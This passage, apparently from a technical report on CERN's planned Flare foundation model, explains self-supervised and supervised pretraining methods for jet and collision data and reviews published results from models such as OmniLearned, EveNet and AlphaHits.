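In masked particle modelling, a program hides some of the particles at random, for example B and D. The encoder, which will later serve as the backbone, receives only A and C. A smaller decoder then receives the encoder's output and two placeholders, one for the more energetic missing particle and one for the other. (If the placeholders were identical, the network would have to give the same answer for both.) For each placeholder, the decoder gives every code a probability, and the loss adds up the errors for the hidden particles:

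$$L = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hidden}} \log p(k_i \mid \text{visible particles})$$

If the network assigns a 20% probability to code 87 for the first placeholder and 5% to code 655 for the second, the loss is 1.6 + 3.0 = 4.6. Spreading the probability evenly over all codes would give a loss of 18. To do better than that, the network has to learn how the particles in a jet depend on one another. In real training, the program hides about 40% of the particles. Physicists discard the decoder when training ends.

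Next-token prediction, which OmniJet-α uses, goes through the same jet in order of momentum. The sequence is a start marker, 412, 87, 1930, 655 and a stop marker, and the network predicts each entry from the ones before it:

$$L = -\sum_j \log p(k_j \mid k_{j-1}, \dots, k_1, \text{start})$$

The network makes five predictions for the four-particle jet, one for each particle and one that the jet ends after D. Suppose it gives the correct entries probabilities of 1%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 50%. The product of these is 1 in 40,000, the chance that the network would produce exactly this jet if it chose each entry at random according to its own probabilities. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that number, 10.6.

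A network trained this way can therefore generate new jets without further training. It begins with the start marker, draws one code after another and finishes when it draws the stop marker. But during pretraining, its description of each particle can depend only on that particle and earlier ones. Its description of A can't depend on B, C or D, whereas masked modelling lets all visible particles influence one another.

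### Comparing jets and predicting descriptions

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar latent representations to two versions of the same thing. RS3L, short for re-simulation-based self-supervised learning, makes these versions with the simulation. It keeps the initial high-energy process fixed and reruns the later steps, in which quarks and gluons turn into sprays of hadrons and the hadrons hit the detector. The results are two different jets with the same origin. RS3L follows an image-recognition method called SimCLR, whose loss for jet $i$ and its partner $i'$ is

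$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_i,\,z_{i'})/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s(z_i,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $z$ is a jet's latent representation, $s$ measures how similar two representations are, and $\tau$ is a constant that determines how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The sum covers the partner and all other jets in the batch. If the partner and three unrelated jets are all equally similar to jet $i$, the loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. It falls towards zero as the partner becomes more similar to jet $i$ and the others become less similar.

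The method teaches the network to ignore the random differences between the two versions, which should help it identify what started a jet. It seems less suitable for reconstruction, which has to measure the particles that this one jet produced. RS3L also can't use real collisions, because nobody can rerun them. *Large-Scale Pretraining and Finetuning for Efficient Jet Classification in Particle Physics* (2024) avoids this limitation by slightly altering the jet itself to make the second version.

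HEP-JEPA uses prediction in latent space. Hallin explains that it groups a jet's particles into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers, hides some of the patches and predicts their representations from the rest. In simplified form, the loss is the distance between the predicted representation $\hat s_m$ and the actual one $s_m$:

$$L = \sum_{m\,\in\,\text{hidden}} \lVert \hat s_m - s_m \rVert^2$$

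In the toy jet, A and B could form one patch and C and D another. The network would have to predict only the description of D's patch, not that D has exactly 5 GeV. This spares it from learning random details, but it could also succeed trivially by describing every patch with the same numbers. Models of this type usually prevent that by taking the target description from a second, slowly changing copy of the network.

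OmniLearn combines supervised classification with diffusion, a method for generating data. Diffusion mixes the real particle values $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and trains the network to work out what the noise was. The simplified loss has one term for each task:

$$L = -\log p(\text{correct type}) + \lVert \hat\epsilon - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

The first term needs labels, unlike the second. Diffusion works with continuous values, so OmniLearn needs no codebook. According to Hallin, its developers chose these tasks because pretraining on the kind of task physicists will need later effectively enlarges that task's training set.

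### Output heads and prompts

The usual way to add a task after pretraining is to attach a new output head to the backbone. To turn OmniJet-α from a jet generator into a tagger, Birk and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next code with a head that sums the backbone's output over all particles and converts the result into a probability for each type of jet. Fine-tuning the whole network worked slightly better than keeping the backbone fixed and training only the head.

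This small difference matters for Flare because a fixed backbone would leave the calibrations of existing tasks valid. If each group fine-tuned the whole network for its own task, the groups would again have many separate large models.

Heads can also give answers about parts of a jet. Leigh, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Is Tokenization Needed for Masked Particle Modelling?*, used one head that classifies the whole jet, another that determines the origin of each track, and a third that decides whether two tracks $i$ and $j$ started at the same vertex:

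$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(G(|F(z_i) - F(z_j)|)\big)$$

$F$ and $G$ are small networks, $z_i$ is the backbone's output for track $i$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. A jet with four tracks has six pairs to check. ATLAS's GN2 tagger produces the same three kinds of output, but learns them all at once instead of adding them to a pretrained backbone.

Kakati and colleagues replace the heads with prompts. A prompt contains no sentences; it lists the kinds of object the user wants and then supplies the ones the user has. The model handles seven kinds: tracks, clusters, calorimeter cells, particles from an existing reconstruction program, true particles, true jets, and the share of each cell's energy that came from charged particles. It performs particle flow when the user supplies tracks and clusters and requests true particles, and it simulates the detector when the inputs and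 outputs are swapped.

Training draws up to three kinds of input and up to three kinds of output at random, which makes 1,302 possible tasks for one set of weights. Kakati and colleagues built two versions. One generates its output code by code, as OmniJet-α does. The other first predicts the number of objects and then predicts all the objects at once, which is faster but can lead to contradictions. For example, both versions describe a direction by its sine and cosine, whose squares must add up to one. The squares added up almost exactly to one in the code-by-code version, but in the parallel version the sum for tracks typically varied by about 0.2, and the researchers had to correct it afterwards.

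Prompts work only for kinds of object the model was trained on. None of the seven is a label such as "bottom jet", so this model can't tag jets without a new kind of token or a separate head. Flare's four planned uses include reconstruction, which fits prompting well, and anomaly detection, which requires a score. Combining prompts and heads may therefore be simplest.

### Which pretraining task works best?

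Two studies compare some of these tasks directly. Leigh and colleagues kept masked particle modelling and changed only whether the network predicted learned codes, codes from a simpler grouping method called k-means, or the continuous values themselves. For the continuous values, they tried plain regression and two generative methods that predict a full distribution.

The researchers first repeated the original design from an earlier paper, trained a classifier on the fixed backbone and measured how often it identified the correct jet type out of ten. Accuracy was 56.2% with K-means codes and 48.9% with plain regression. After several improvements to the network and its inputs, it rose to 84.0% with the codes and 83.3% with regression. The largest single gain for regression, almost 16 percentage points, came from replacing a simple decoder with a transformer, so the codes had mostly been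 compensating for a weak decoder.

When Leigh and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on 100 million labelled jets, all five methods scored between 85.0% and 85.3%, compared with 84.3% without pretraining. K-means codes were slightly ahead with the most labelled data, while one of the generative methods was best at identifying bottom and charm jets and at finding vertices. Plain regression did best in a test resembling an anomaly search, in which the researchers hid 500 top-quark jets in one of two large samples of ordinary jets. Flare's developers could therefore leave out the codebook without losing much, at least for masked modelling of jets.

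The 2025 study by Birk and colleagues compared masked modelling with next-token prediction. They pretrained networks on JetClass, then fine-tuned them to recognise top-quark jets in a different dataset. The networks pretrained with masked modelling performed best. Next-token prediction usually helped too, but less. With only 1,000 labelled jets, it was slightly worse than no pretraining by one measure.

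To find out why, they trained a masked model in which each particle could only use information from earlier ones in the list. It performed about as well as next-token prediction. Much of the advantage of masked modelling therefore comes from letting each particle use information from both earlier and later ones, rather than from hiding particles. A network trained on both tasks tagged jets almost as well as the purely masked one and generated them as well as the purely next-token one. Training on several tasks therefore looks like the safer choice for Flare, which has many intended uses.

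The studies disagree about whether pretraining still helps when there is a lot of labelled data. On JetClass, Leigh and colleagues found an advantage of up to one percentage point with 100 million labelled jets, while Birk and colleagues found none for next-token prediction with a million or more. The two studies used different networks and inputs. Leigh and colleagues also trained for at most 200,000 steps, compared with at most a million for Birk and colleagues, so their network without pretraining may have had less time to catch up. Neither study included RS3L, HEP-JEPA or OmniLearn.

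### Are labels enough?

Language models learn mostly by self-supervision because nobody could label all their text. Collider physicists have a real choice, because simulation supplies labels.

| Pretraining task | Example | Labels needed? | Simulation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Particle Transformer | yes | yes |
| Masked particles | Masked particle modelling | no | no |
| Next token | OmniJet-α | no | no |
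| Contrastive | RS3L | no | yes |
| Latent prediction | HEP-JEPA | no | no |
| Classification and diffusion | OmniLearn | yes | yes |

For tagging, the evidence currently favours pretraining with labels. Birk and colleagues acknowledge that taggers pretrained on labelled jets still outperform theirs. Labels may not explain the whole difference, because some of those taggers also have physics built in, such as Particle Transformer's extra term for pairs of particles. But if simulated labels are available and the goal is tagging, there is little reason to ignore them.

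The main technical argument for self-supervision is that a jet label contains very little information. A label that identifies one of ten jet types contains 3.3 bits, whereas the codes for 20 hidden particles in a 50-particle jet contain up to 260 bits, although much of that is unpredictable randomness. The argument is weaker for whole events, because simulation provides a correct answer for each of thousands of tracks and clusters. MLPF was trained only on such answers, and its internal representations still helped with jet tagging and missing momentum.

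Self-supervised models can also train on real collisions as well as simulated ones, which avoids the computing demands and flaws of simulation. A model that needs labels can't use CERN's exabyte of recorded data in the same way. Hallin writes that nobody yet knows whether pretraining on simulation instead of real data harms a model. CERN has announced only simulated training data for Flare, so its developers could rely entirely on labels. Adding a task such as masked modelling would let them continue the training on real collisions later.

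## What have foundation models for jets achieved?

CERN plans to start Flare as a foundation model for jets, and physicists have already built several such models. In most published tests, a pretrained network tags jets better than the same network trained from scratch (from random weights, using only the task's own labelled jets). But the gain tends to shrink as the number of labelled jets grows, and the LHC experiments can simulate hundreds of millions of them for their main taggers. The value of Flare's first phase depends largely on how much pretraining still helps with that many labelled jets.

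### OmniLearn

OmniLearn, released in 2024, has just under 2 million parameters and fits on a single GPU. It learned to classify and generate the 100 million jets of JetClass, which come from a fast, simplified simulation. The experiments need taggers that work with full simulation, which takes far more computing per jet. In *Solving Key Challenges in Collider Physics with Foundation Models*, Mikuni and Nachman (2024) tested whether pretraining on jets from the fast simulation reduces the number of fully simulated jets a tagger needs. They fine-tuned OmniLearn to recognise top-quark jets in a fully simulated ATLAS dataset with pileup.

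After fine-tuning on 4 million jets, OmniLearn had a background rejection of 172 at 50% efficiency, compared with 147 for the same network trained from scratch. With 40 million jets, the figures were 207 and 201. Pretraining improved rejection by 17% with the smaller training set but only 3% with the larger one.

Much of the progress since ParticleNet, the previous best tagger, came from the new network design. Mikuni and Nachman emphasise that OmniLearn beat ParticleNet with only a tenth of the data, scoring 172 against 154. But the same design without pretraining reached 201 on the full dataset. If rejection rises steadily each time the training set doubles, pretraining was worth about as much as tripling the 4 million labelled jets in OmniLearn's tenth of the data.

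Pretraining also saved time. Physicists use unfolding to correct a measured distribution for detector distortions, and one unfolding method requires training up to tens of thousands of networks to estimate the uncertainties. OmniLearn learned unfolding about twice as fast as a network with random starting weights. *A Method to Simultaneously Facilitate All Jet Physics Tasks* (2025) reports better or faster results on eight datasets besides JetClass, including some from other types of collision.

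### OmniLearned and its billion jets

Bhimji, Harris and colleagues (2025) presented a much larger successor, OmniLearned, in *Foundation Model Framework for All Tasks Involving Jet Physics*. They pretrained it on 1.06 billion jets from seven public datasets. Most are simulated, but 125 million come from real CMS collisions. These real jets have no labels, so the network learned to recognise which dataset they belonged to. OmniLearned comes in sizes of 3 million, 58 million and 423 million parameters.

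The first test was a public benchmark for top-quark jets, with 1.2 million simulated jets for training:

| Parameters | Rejection at 50% efficiency, from scratch | Pretrained | Rejection at 30% efficiency, from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 505 | 565 | 2,167 | 2,637 |
| 58 million | 482 | 656 | 1,861 | 3,208 |
| 423 million | not given | 688 | not given | 3,486 |

Without pretraining, the 58-million-parameter network did worse than the small one, probably because 1.2 million jets are too few to train a network of that size, but with pretraining the larger networks did better. This is a good argument for Flare, since a very large network needs a very large training set and most single tasks don't have one.

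However, OmniLearned's pretraining data included 178 million ATLAS jets labelled as top-quark jets or ordinary ones. Its improvement on the benchmark may therefore come mainly from extra labelled top-quark jets rather than from general knowledge of jets. A version of Particle Transformer pretrained on only the 100 million jets of JetClass matched the largest OmniLearned at 50% efficiency, with a rejection of 691, but fell behind at 30% efficiency, with a rejection of 2,766.

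OmniLearned has built-in terms for the angle and mass of each pair of particles, similar to those in Particle Transformer. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained a plain transformer without such terms on the same billion jets. Their 397-million-parameter version, ParticleViT, reached 651 and 3,008 on the benchmark, somewhat below the largest OmniLearned, and roughly matched OmniLearned at separating quark jets from gluon jets. The comparison slightly favours ParticleViT because Uslu and colleagues reported the best test result from each training run. Still, built-in physics seems to matter less with a billion jets than it did in earlier, smaller tests, so Mistral's experience with general-purpose transformers may be more useful than those tests suggested. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), an ATLAS thesis,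 predicts that future gains in tagging will come mainly from scale rather than from physics added by hand.

### Bottom-quark jets in ATLAS simulation

A second test comes closer to the conditions Flare would work in. Bhimji and colleagues used all 168 million fully simulated jets that ATLAS has published for bottom-quark tagging. They compared their networks with a version of GN2, the current ATLAS tagger, trained on the same jets. Like GN2, their networks also learned to predict the origin of each track. For this, Bhimji and colleagues reused the part of OmniLearned that had learned to generate jets.

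| Network | Charm-jet rejection | Light-jet rejection | Tau-jet rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GN2 | 45.5 | 1,097 | 245 |
| 3 million parameters, from scratch | 55.7 | 1,512 | 409 |
| 3 million parameters, pretrained | 61.4 | 1,726 | 459 |
| 58 million parameters, from scratch | 63.6 | 1,772 | 494 |
| 58 million parameters, pretrained | 66.5 | 1,853 | 493 |

At an efficiency of 70%, the best network rejects light jets 69% better than GN2, but the same network without pretraining rejects them 62% better. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from the network's design and size.

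Judging by the figures from Giacalone, ATLAS's next tagger, GN3, improves on GN2 by more than OmniLearned does. The comparison is rough because GN3 also uses neutral particles and the test samples differ, but it gives no reason to think that OmniLearned is ahead of ATLAS's own taggers. The practical benefit of pretraining here was faster training, since the 58-million-parameter network needed less than half as many updates as it did from scratch.

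### Finding the top quark as an anomaly

Pretraining made the most difference in a search for anomalies in real CMS data. Bhimji and colleagues searched for the top quark in jets that CMS recorded in 2016, without specifying what the network should look for. About 0.1% of those jets should come from top quarks.

They set aside the jets with masses between 140 and 220 GeV, a range that includes the top quark's mass. They fine-tuned one copy of OmniLearned on jets with masses just outside this range to teach it what ordinary jets look like, then used it to generate artificial ordinary jets within the range. Another fine-tuned copy learned to tell the real jets in the range from the artificial ones. This would be impossible if every real jet were ordinary and the artificial ones were perfect. They then kept the real jets that looked least like the artificial ones and checked whether their masses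 formed a bump.

The networks trained from scratch found little, and the one with 58 million parameters found no signal. The pretrained networks found the top quark with a significance above the usual discovery threshold. Extra simulation could not have replaced pretraining here, because the method learns from recorded jets, whose number is limited. Mikuni and Nachman had already found a similar advantage in simulated data, where OmniLearn became sensitive to a hidden signal at about 600 events, while an earlier method needed about 1,400.

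The CMS test was easier than a real search. The researchers knew which masses to examine, the pretraining data had contained labelled top-quark jets, and some of the pretraining jets came from the same CMS dataset. They also describe the signal's statistical significance as approximate. In a variation without fine-tuning, they used only the network's scores for other jets with three cores, not its top-quark categories, and the signal was still clearly visible. The larger networks did slightly worse in this variation, probably because they had learned more of the simulation's flaws.

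### OmniJet-α and HEP-JEPA

Birk and colleagues pretrained OmniJet-α to generate jets, then fine-tuned it to distinguish top-quark jets from light-quark and gluon jets. With few labelled jets, it was up to 17 percentage points more accurate than the same network trained from scratch, but with the largest training set the advantage was only a few points. The pretraining and test jets both came from the JetClass dataset, so the result is evidence of transfer between tasks, but transfer between simulations or detectors was not tested.

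*Aspen Open Jets* (2024) later tested the same model, OmniJet-α, on a harder task. The model first learned from real CMS jets, nearly all from light quarks and gluons, and then learned to generate simulated top-quark jets. It reproduced the top quark's mass well after fine-tuning on 10,000 jets, about a tenth as many as it needed when trained from scratch.

HEP-JEPA also pretrains on JetClass, by predicting the latent representations of hidden patches. Its inputs are the particles' momenta and directions and some physical relations between patches. Hallin lists it among the models that meet her condition of performing better with pretraining than without. But its published tests cover only classification, so there is less evidence than for OmniJet-α or OmniLearned that it can serve as a base for different kinds of task.

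### From narrow jets to wide ones

ATLAS uses narrow jets, with a radius of 0.4, for most bottom-quark tagging. When a Higgs boson with a momentum of 500 GeV decays into two bottom quarks, they are only about 0.5 apart, so narrow jets around them would overlap. Physicists therefore collect both quarks in one wide jet, typically with a radius of 1.0, and train a separate tagger for it.

Alberti, Froch and colleagues (2026), in the conference talk *Jet representations transfer across radii*, tested whether this separation is necessary. They adapted a narrow-jet tagger, pretrained on billions of simulated ATLAS jets, to recognise Higgs bosons in wide jets. They report that what the tagger had learned carried over, which suggests that some of the features it used are common to both kinds of jet. The University of Bern's summary of the talk gives no figures for the gain. OmniLearned's bottom-quark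 test offers some evidence of transfer from wide jets to narrow ones, because much of the model's pretraining used energetic jets with radii of 0.8 or 1.0 and the test used narrow ATLAS jets.

### Does pretraining help when labels are plentiful?

The OmniLearn and OmniLearned results show how the gain varies with the amount of labelled data. All figures are at 50% efficiency, except those for bottom-quark jets, which are at 70%.

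| Labelled jets for the task | Task | Network | Gain in rejection from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | top quark, fast simulation | OmniLearned, 3 million parameters | 12% |
| 1.2 million | top quark, fast simulation | OmniLearned, 58 million parameters | 36% |
| 1.6 million | quark or gluon, no detector simulation | OmniLearned, 58 million parameters | 5% |
| 4 million | top quark, full simulation | OmniLearn | 17% |
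| 40 million | top quark, full simulation | OmniLearn | 3% |
| 168 million | bottom quark against light jets, full simulation | OmniLearned, 3 million parameters | 14% |
| 168 million | bottom quark against light jets, full simulation | OmniLearned, 58 million parameters | 5% |

The gain from pretraining nearly disappears when the data grows from 4 to 40 million jets, which is the cleanest comparison because nothing else changes. The other rows show that the task and network size matter too. Pretraining still helped a 3-million-parameter network noticeably with 168 million labelled jets, but an experiment could have got a slightly better tagger by training the larger network from scratch. The remaining 5% gain for the larger network would improve a search's sensitivity by only about 2%.

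In *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026) varied the number of labelled jets more systematically. They pretrained three sizes of network on JetClass with seven combinations of tasks, then fine-tuned them on between 1,000 and 1.2 million jets from the top-tagging benchmark. Pretraining on classification alone worked best with all 1.2 million jets, while combining classification with masked particle modelling worked best with 10,000. Networks pretrained only to generate jets were no better at tagging than networks trained from scratch, and sometimes worse. This differs from the OmniJet-α result, perhaps because these networks, unlike OmniJet-α, generated all the particles in a jet together.

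More pretraining did not always help, either. With 10,000 labelled jets, the smallest network hardly benefited on average from a larger pretraining set, though with 1.2 million it did. The largest network, with about 51 million parameters, reached its best tagging performance well before pretraining finished. *A Lightweight Foundation Model for Collider Physics with Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026) found more consistent gains with public ATLAS data. Pretraining improved bottom-quark tagging and the estimates of jet mass and momentum at every training set size, and it helped most when there were few labels.

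For bottom-quark tagging, ATLAS can also simulate more labelled jets. It trained an 86-million-parameter tagger directly on 7.7 billion of them. At strict thresholds, this improved the rejection of charm jets by a factor of up to 1.8, and of light jets by up to 1.4, over a 12-million-parameter tagger trained on 417 million jets. The larger network and the extra data both contributed, so these gains can't be compared directly with those from pretraining. But they are much larger than 5%, and CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws* reports no sign yet that the improvement is levelling off. CMS has also studied larger taggers for this task, according to *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026).

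The evidence so far supports pretraining for tasks with fewer training jets, such as a tagger for one rare decay, and for anomaly searches that learn from recorded data. It doesn't support a large gain from pretraining where labelled simulation is plentiful. Alberti and colleagues' work suggests that an experiment can combine the two approaches by training a very large tagger on its most important task, where it has the most labels, and using that tagger as the starting point for others.

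### What a jet-level Flare would have to show

Another record on the top-tagging benchmark would be weak evidence for Flare, because overall accuracy there stayed at 94.4% as OmniLearned grew from 3 million to 423 million parameters. A better test would use the largest labelled dataset that ATLAS or CMS has for bottom-quark tagging. Flare's developers could train the same network with and without pretraining, then compare both versions with GN3 and the 86-million-parameter tagger on identical inputs. If Flare has 175 billion parameters, it will be about 400 times the size of the largest OmniLearned, and a 5% gain would make that size hard to justify. The gain would also have to remain after calibration with real collisions, and CERN lists whether it would as an open question even for ATLAS's own larger tagger.

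Flare would then have to perform several tasks well with one shared backbone. Bhimji and colleagues instead fine-tuned all of OmniLearned's weights for each task. *A Lightweight Foundation Model for Collider Physics with Multi-Domain Adaptation* found that a fixed backbone was competitive when labels were scarce, but that fine-tuning all the weights worked best overall. The experiments may therefore have to give up some accuracy for the simpler maintenance a shared model could bring.

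The range of pretraining tasks also matters. Elsharkawy and colleagues found that networks pretrained without any generation task were worse at generating jets than networks trained from scratch. Flare's developers can't assume that a model trained to tag jets will also measure them well or flag unusual ones, so they will probably have to include tasks like those in the pretraining.

The model is also hard to run, because physicists have to process billions of jets. *Towards Foundation Models on Hardware Accelerators for Particle Physics* (2026) uses the 423-million-parameter OmniLearned design as a teacher to train smaller networks, much as CMS trained CICADA. Flare's jet model would have to be a better teacher than OmniLearned to be useful in this way.

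## Has any pretrained model handled a whole collision?

No published model does everything that CERN and Mistral plan for Flare's second phase. Some pretrained networks analyse whole collisions, but only after other software has turned the detector signals into jets, electrons and muons. Others start from hits, but they leave out pileup, use only one part of the detector, or only find tracks. Pierini told Duncombe that the second phase might fail, and the existing models give some idea of what makes it difficult.

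A model that starts from reconstructed objects can help physicists analyse events, but only one that starts from hits, cells or clusters could take over reconstruction.

### EveNet starts after reconstruction

Bumblebee, an early whole-event model from 2024, learned from simulated pairs of top quarks by filling in particles that its developers had hidden. *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier whole-event models as limited to a few tasks or a narrow range of processes, and presents a much broader model called EveNet.

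EveNet takes as input the jets, electrons and muons in an event, each with its momentum, direction and, where relevant, charge or flavour tag. Its backbone has 18.8 million parameters. Hsu and colleagues generated about 3 billion collisions with a fast detector simulation, kept the 500 million that passed basic selections, then trained on 70% of those and validated on the rest. The events cover ten kinds of process, including multijet events, top-quark pairs and Higgs bosons that decay to W bosons. Rare processes appear about as often as common ones, so the network has enough examples of each.

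In the first stage of pretraining, the network learned to restore hidden objects as the hidden share rose from 30% to 100%. At 100%, it was generating whole events. In the second stage, it continued this task while also learning to identify the process and predict the neutrinos' momenta. Hsu and colleagues then fine-tuned the backbone together with one or more heads for each later task. One head classifies events, and another works out which jets and leptons came from the same parent particle.

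They measured success in searches by how much a selection improves the sensitivity:

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\epsilon_S}{\sqrt{\epsilon_B}}$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ is the share of signal events that pass and $\epsilon_B$ is the share of background events that pass. A selection that keeps 40% of the signal and 1% of the background improves the sensitivity by a factor of $0.4/\sqrt{0.01} = 4$.

EveNet's most striking result comes from a simulated search for an exotic Higgs decay, in which the Higgs boson turns into two unknown particles of 30 GeV that each decay to two bottom quarks. The pretraining data contained no such decays. EveNet reached an improvement of 4.1, compared with 1.6 for the same network trained from scratch and 1.4 for SPANet, a specialised transformer that classifies events and matches jets to their parent particles. Getting from 1.6 to 4.1 by collecting more data would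 take about 6.6 times as many collisions. With 10,000 training events, EveNet reached 1.7, more than either of the other networks reached with 300,000.

This gain is far larger than the few per cent that pretraining adds to jet taggers when labelled data is plentiful. But the comparison may have favoured pretraining, because all the networks had about 20 million parameters. That is a lot to train from scratch on 300,000 events, and a smaller specialised network might have done better.

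A second search supports this suspicion, because Hsu and colleagues also tested methods that suit small samples. The signal was a heavy new particle that decays to a lighter one and a Higgs boson, with 121 combinations of masses and between 1,000 and 10,000 signal events for each. On average, EveNet's best improvement was 50% higher than that of the network trained from scratch, but only 20% higher than that of boosted decision trees and 10% higher than that of TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables of numbers. The test was also more realistic, because it used CMS's full simulation with pileup, neither of which was part of EveNet's pretraining. A gain of 10–20% over good conventional methods is therefore probably the better guide to what a whole-event model would add.

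The third simulated test measured quantum entanglement between top quarks. Training on 15,000 events gave a statistical uncertainty of 3.9% with pretraining and 5.6% without. With 1.5 million events, the uncertainties were 3.3% and about 3.5%, so pretraining helps less when labelled events are plentiful, as it does for jets. A version of EveNet pretrained only to restore hidden objects had an uncertainty of 6.2% with 15,000 events, worse than no pretraining, which is another argument for using the labels that simulation supplies.

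EveNet also found a known particle in recorded CMS collisions, so it is a good precedent for Pierini's idea of an event representation that analyses could start from. It is a poor precedent for reconstruction, because any neutral hadron that particle flow misses is also missing from EveNet's input.

### The cost of attention

Attention compares 10,000 pairs when an event is described by 100 particles, and 100 million when it is described by 10,000 hits. Attention therefore takes 10,000 times as much computing for an input 100 times as long.

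The other parts of a transformer process each token separately, so their cost grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. In the usual design, one layer needs roughly this many multiplications for $n$ tokens:

$$2n^2d + 12nd^2$$

The first term is the computing for attention, the second is the computing for the rest of the layer, and $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The two terms are equal when $n = 6d$. The hit-level transformers described below use $d = 256$, so attention takes more computing than the rest of the layer above about 1,500 hits. At 100,000 hits, it would take about 65 times as much.

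In a network as wide as GPT-3 ($d$ = 12,288), attention takes as much compute as the rest of the network at about 74,000 tokens. If Flare is that wide, attention between all hits would take only slightly more compute than the rest of the network, but only because the rest would already take an enormous amount.

To reduce the number of multiplications, developers have to restrict which hits can exchange information. Van Stroud and colleagues sorted hits by angle, which works less well at low momentum because a particle that curls through a wide range of angles may leave hits far apart in that order. Estimating missing momentum is even harder because it depends on particles in every direction.

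### Pileup and geometry

Pileup makes up most of the input. In *AlphaHits*, Caron, Dobreva and colleagues (2026) simulated top-quark events without pileup and found an average of 2,454 tracker hits per event. TrackML events, which have a similar detector layout and about 200 collisions each, contain about 110,000 hits. Judging by these figures, only about 2% of the hits at the HL-LHC would come from the interesting collision, and pileup would raise the number of pairs of hits about 2,000-fold.

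Most of these hits come from particles that few analyses need. In TrackML, more than 90% of the hits belong to particles with a transverse momentum below 1 GeV. A tracking program can skip reconstructing these particles, but it still has to process their hits.

The detector's geometry causes a different problem. A 20 GeV muon means the same thing in ATLAS and CMS, but a hit in the fifth layer does not, because the layers differ in position, material and sensors. One of Caron and colleagues' networks learns a separate list of numbers for each detector module, and those numbers would be useless in another detector. Signals also vary widely within one detector. In CLD, a proposed detector for a future electron–positron collider, the cells range from pixels 0.025 mm wide to calorimeter tiles 30 mm wide.

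### One jet, down to the calorimeter cells

Kakati and colleagues avoid most of these problems by having their prompted models reconstruct a single jet. They trained the models on 88.9 million simulated events, each with one jet, typically of 46 GeV. The jets contained an average of only 3.6 tracks, 11.6 clusters and 6.7 true particles.

They compared their models with HGPflow, a specialised network for particle flow. The table gives the spread of the measured jet momentum, meaning the width of the range that contains the middle half of the jets.

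| Model | Input | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| HGPflow | tracks and clusters | 7.5% |
| Code by code, trained only for particle flow | tracks and clusters | 7.3% |
| Code by code, trained for 1,302 tasks | tracks and clusters | 7.8% |
| Code by code, trained for 1,302 tasks | tracks, clusters and cells | 7.0% |
| Code by code, trained for 1,302 tasks | tracks, clusters, cells and HGPflow's particles | 6.9% |
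| Parallel, trained only for particle flow | tracks and clusters | 8.4% |
| Parallel, trained for 1,302 tasks | tracks and clusters | 9.0% |

With the standard input, the model trained for every task was slightly less precise than HGPflow, but it became more precise when it could also use the calorimeter cells. The cells evidently contain useful information that the clusters leave out, which supports one of the main hopes for Flare. HGPflow did not receive the cells, so part of the model's advantage over it comes from the input. In the fifth row, the model received a combination of four inputs that it had never seen in training, and it used them at least as well as any combination it had seen.

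Kakati and colleagues also tested whether learning many tasks together helps with each one. They picked eight tasks and trained a separate network from scratch on each, for as many steps as the shared model had spent on that task. The shared model did better on all eight. When the separate networks trained ten times as long, the shared model still did better on five, all of them reconstruction tasks.

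The same weights can also simulate the detector. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the model's output from that of the full simulation and calculated its AUC, the chance that it scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier is guessing, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. The code-by-code model trained on every task imitated tracks and clusters very well, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.53, but failed on calorimeter cells, with an AUC of 0.998.

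The better design will be hard to extend to whole collisions because it produces six codes per particle, one after another. A jet of seven particles needs about 40 steps, and an event with 5,000 particles would need 30,000. The parallel design avoids this problem but is less precise, and a classifier could easily recognise its simulated tracks and clusters, with an AUC of at least 0.97. Generating the leading particle first and the others in parallel recovered some of the precision with a modest increase in computing time.

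### AlphaHits with pileup: tracking only

AlphaHits is the name of two related networks. One finds tracks in full HL-LHC conditions, and the other reconstructs much more of the event but without pileup.

The tracking network processes complete TrackML events of up to 150,000 hits. It has 19.4 million parameters and was trained on 7,830 events. A small network called the Router first assigns each hit to two of 512 groups, based on the hit's position and the likely direction of its track. The main transformer then computes attention only within each group and between selected neighbouring groups. For each hit, it predicts coarse bins for the momentum and direction of the particle that produced it. All hits with the same combination of bins form a candidate track.

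The transformer predicts the right bin for 83–87% of hits, depending on the quantity, and is at most one bin off for 93–98%. A third network, the Refiner, therefore processes neighbouring bins together and moves hits between tracks where necessary.

Caron and colleagues chose fixed bins after comparing them with a learned codebook of 12,000 entries. In small events the codebook did slightly better at first, but its entries have no natural neighbours, so the Refiner couldn't correct its mistakes. A codebook also runs out of entries in large events. If $N$ particles are spread evenly over $K$ codes, the share of particles that have the same code as another particle is about

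$$1 - e^{-N/K}$$

If 10,000 particles were spread evenly at random over a learned codebook's 12,000 codes, about 57% of them would share a code with another particle. With 165,000 combinations of bins, about 6% would share a combination. Learned codebooks work well enough for jets with 50 particles, but Flare's developers couldn't simply reuse one to label the tracks of a whole event.

The TrackML score is the weighted share of hits that a program assigns to the right track. The transformer alone scored 0.844, and the full sequence scored 0.959 for all particles above 0.15 GeV. Caron and colleagues believe this is the highest score reported for the complete task. For comparison, they cite HEPTv2, a specialised transformer that finds 98.6% of tracks with a fake rate of 0.8%, but only for particles above 0.9 GeV and using only hits from the pixel layers. The two results measure different things,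 so they don't show which network is better.

The AlphaHits tracker has two weaknesses. Its score falls to about 0.93 for particles above 10 GeV, which include many of those that matter most for analysis. This happens because an average event contains only about six particles above that energy, so the network had few to train on. The tracker is also slow, taking about 3 seconds per event on an Nvidia H100, while ATLAS's graph network finds tracks in about half a second. The developers of AlphaHits had not yet tried to speed it up.

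### AlphaHits without pileup: nine tasks

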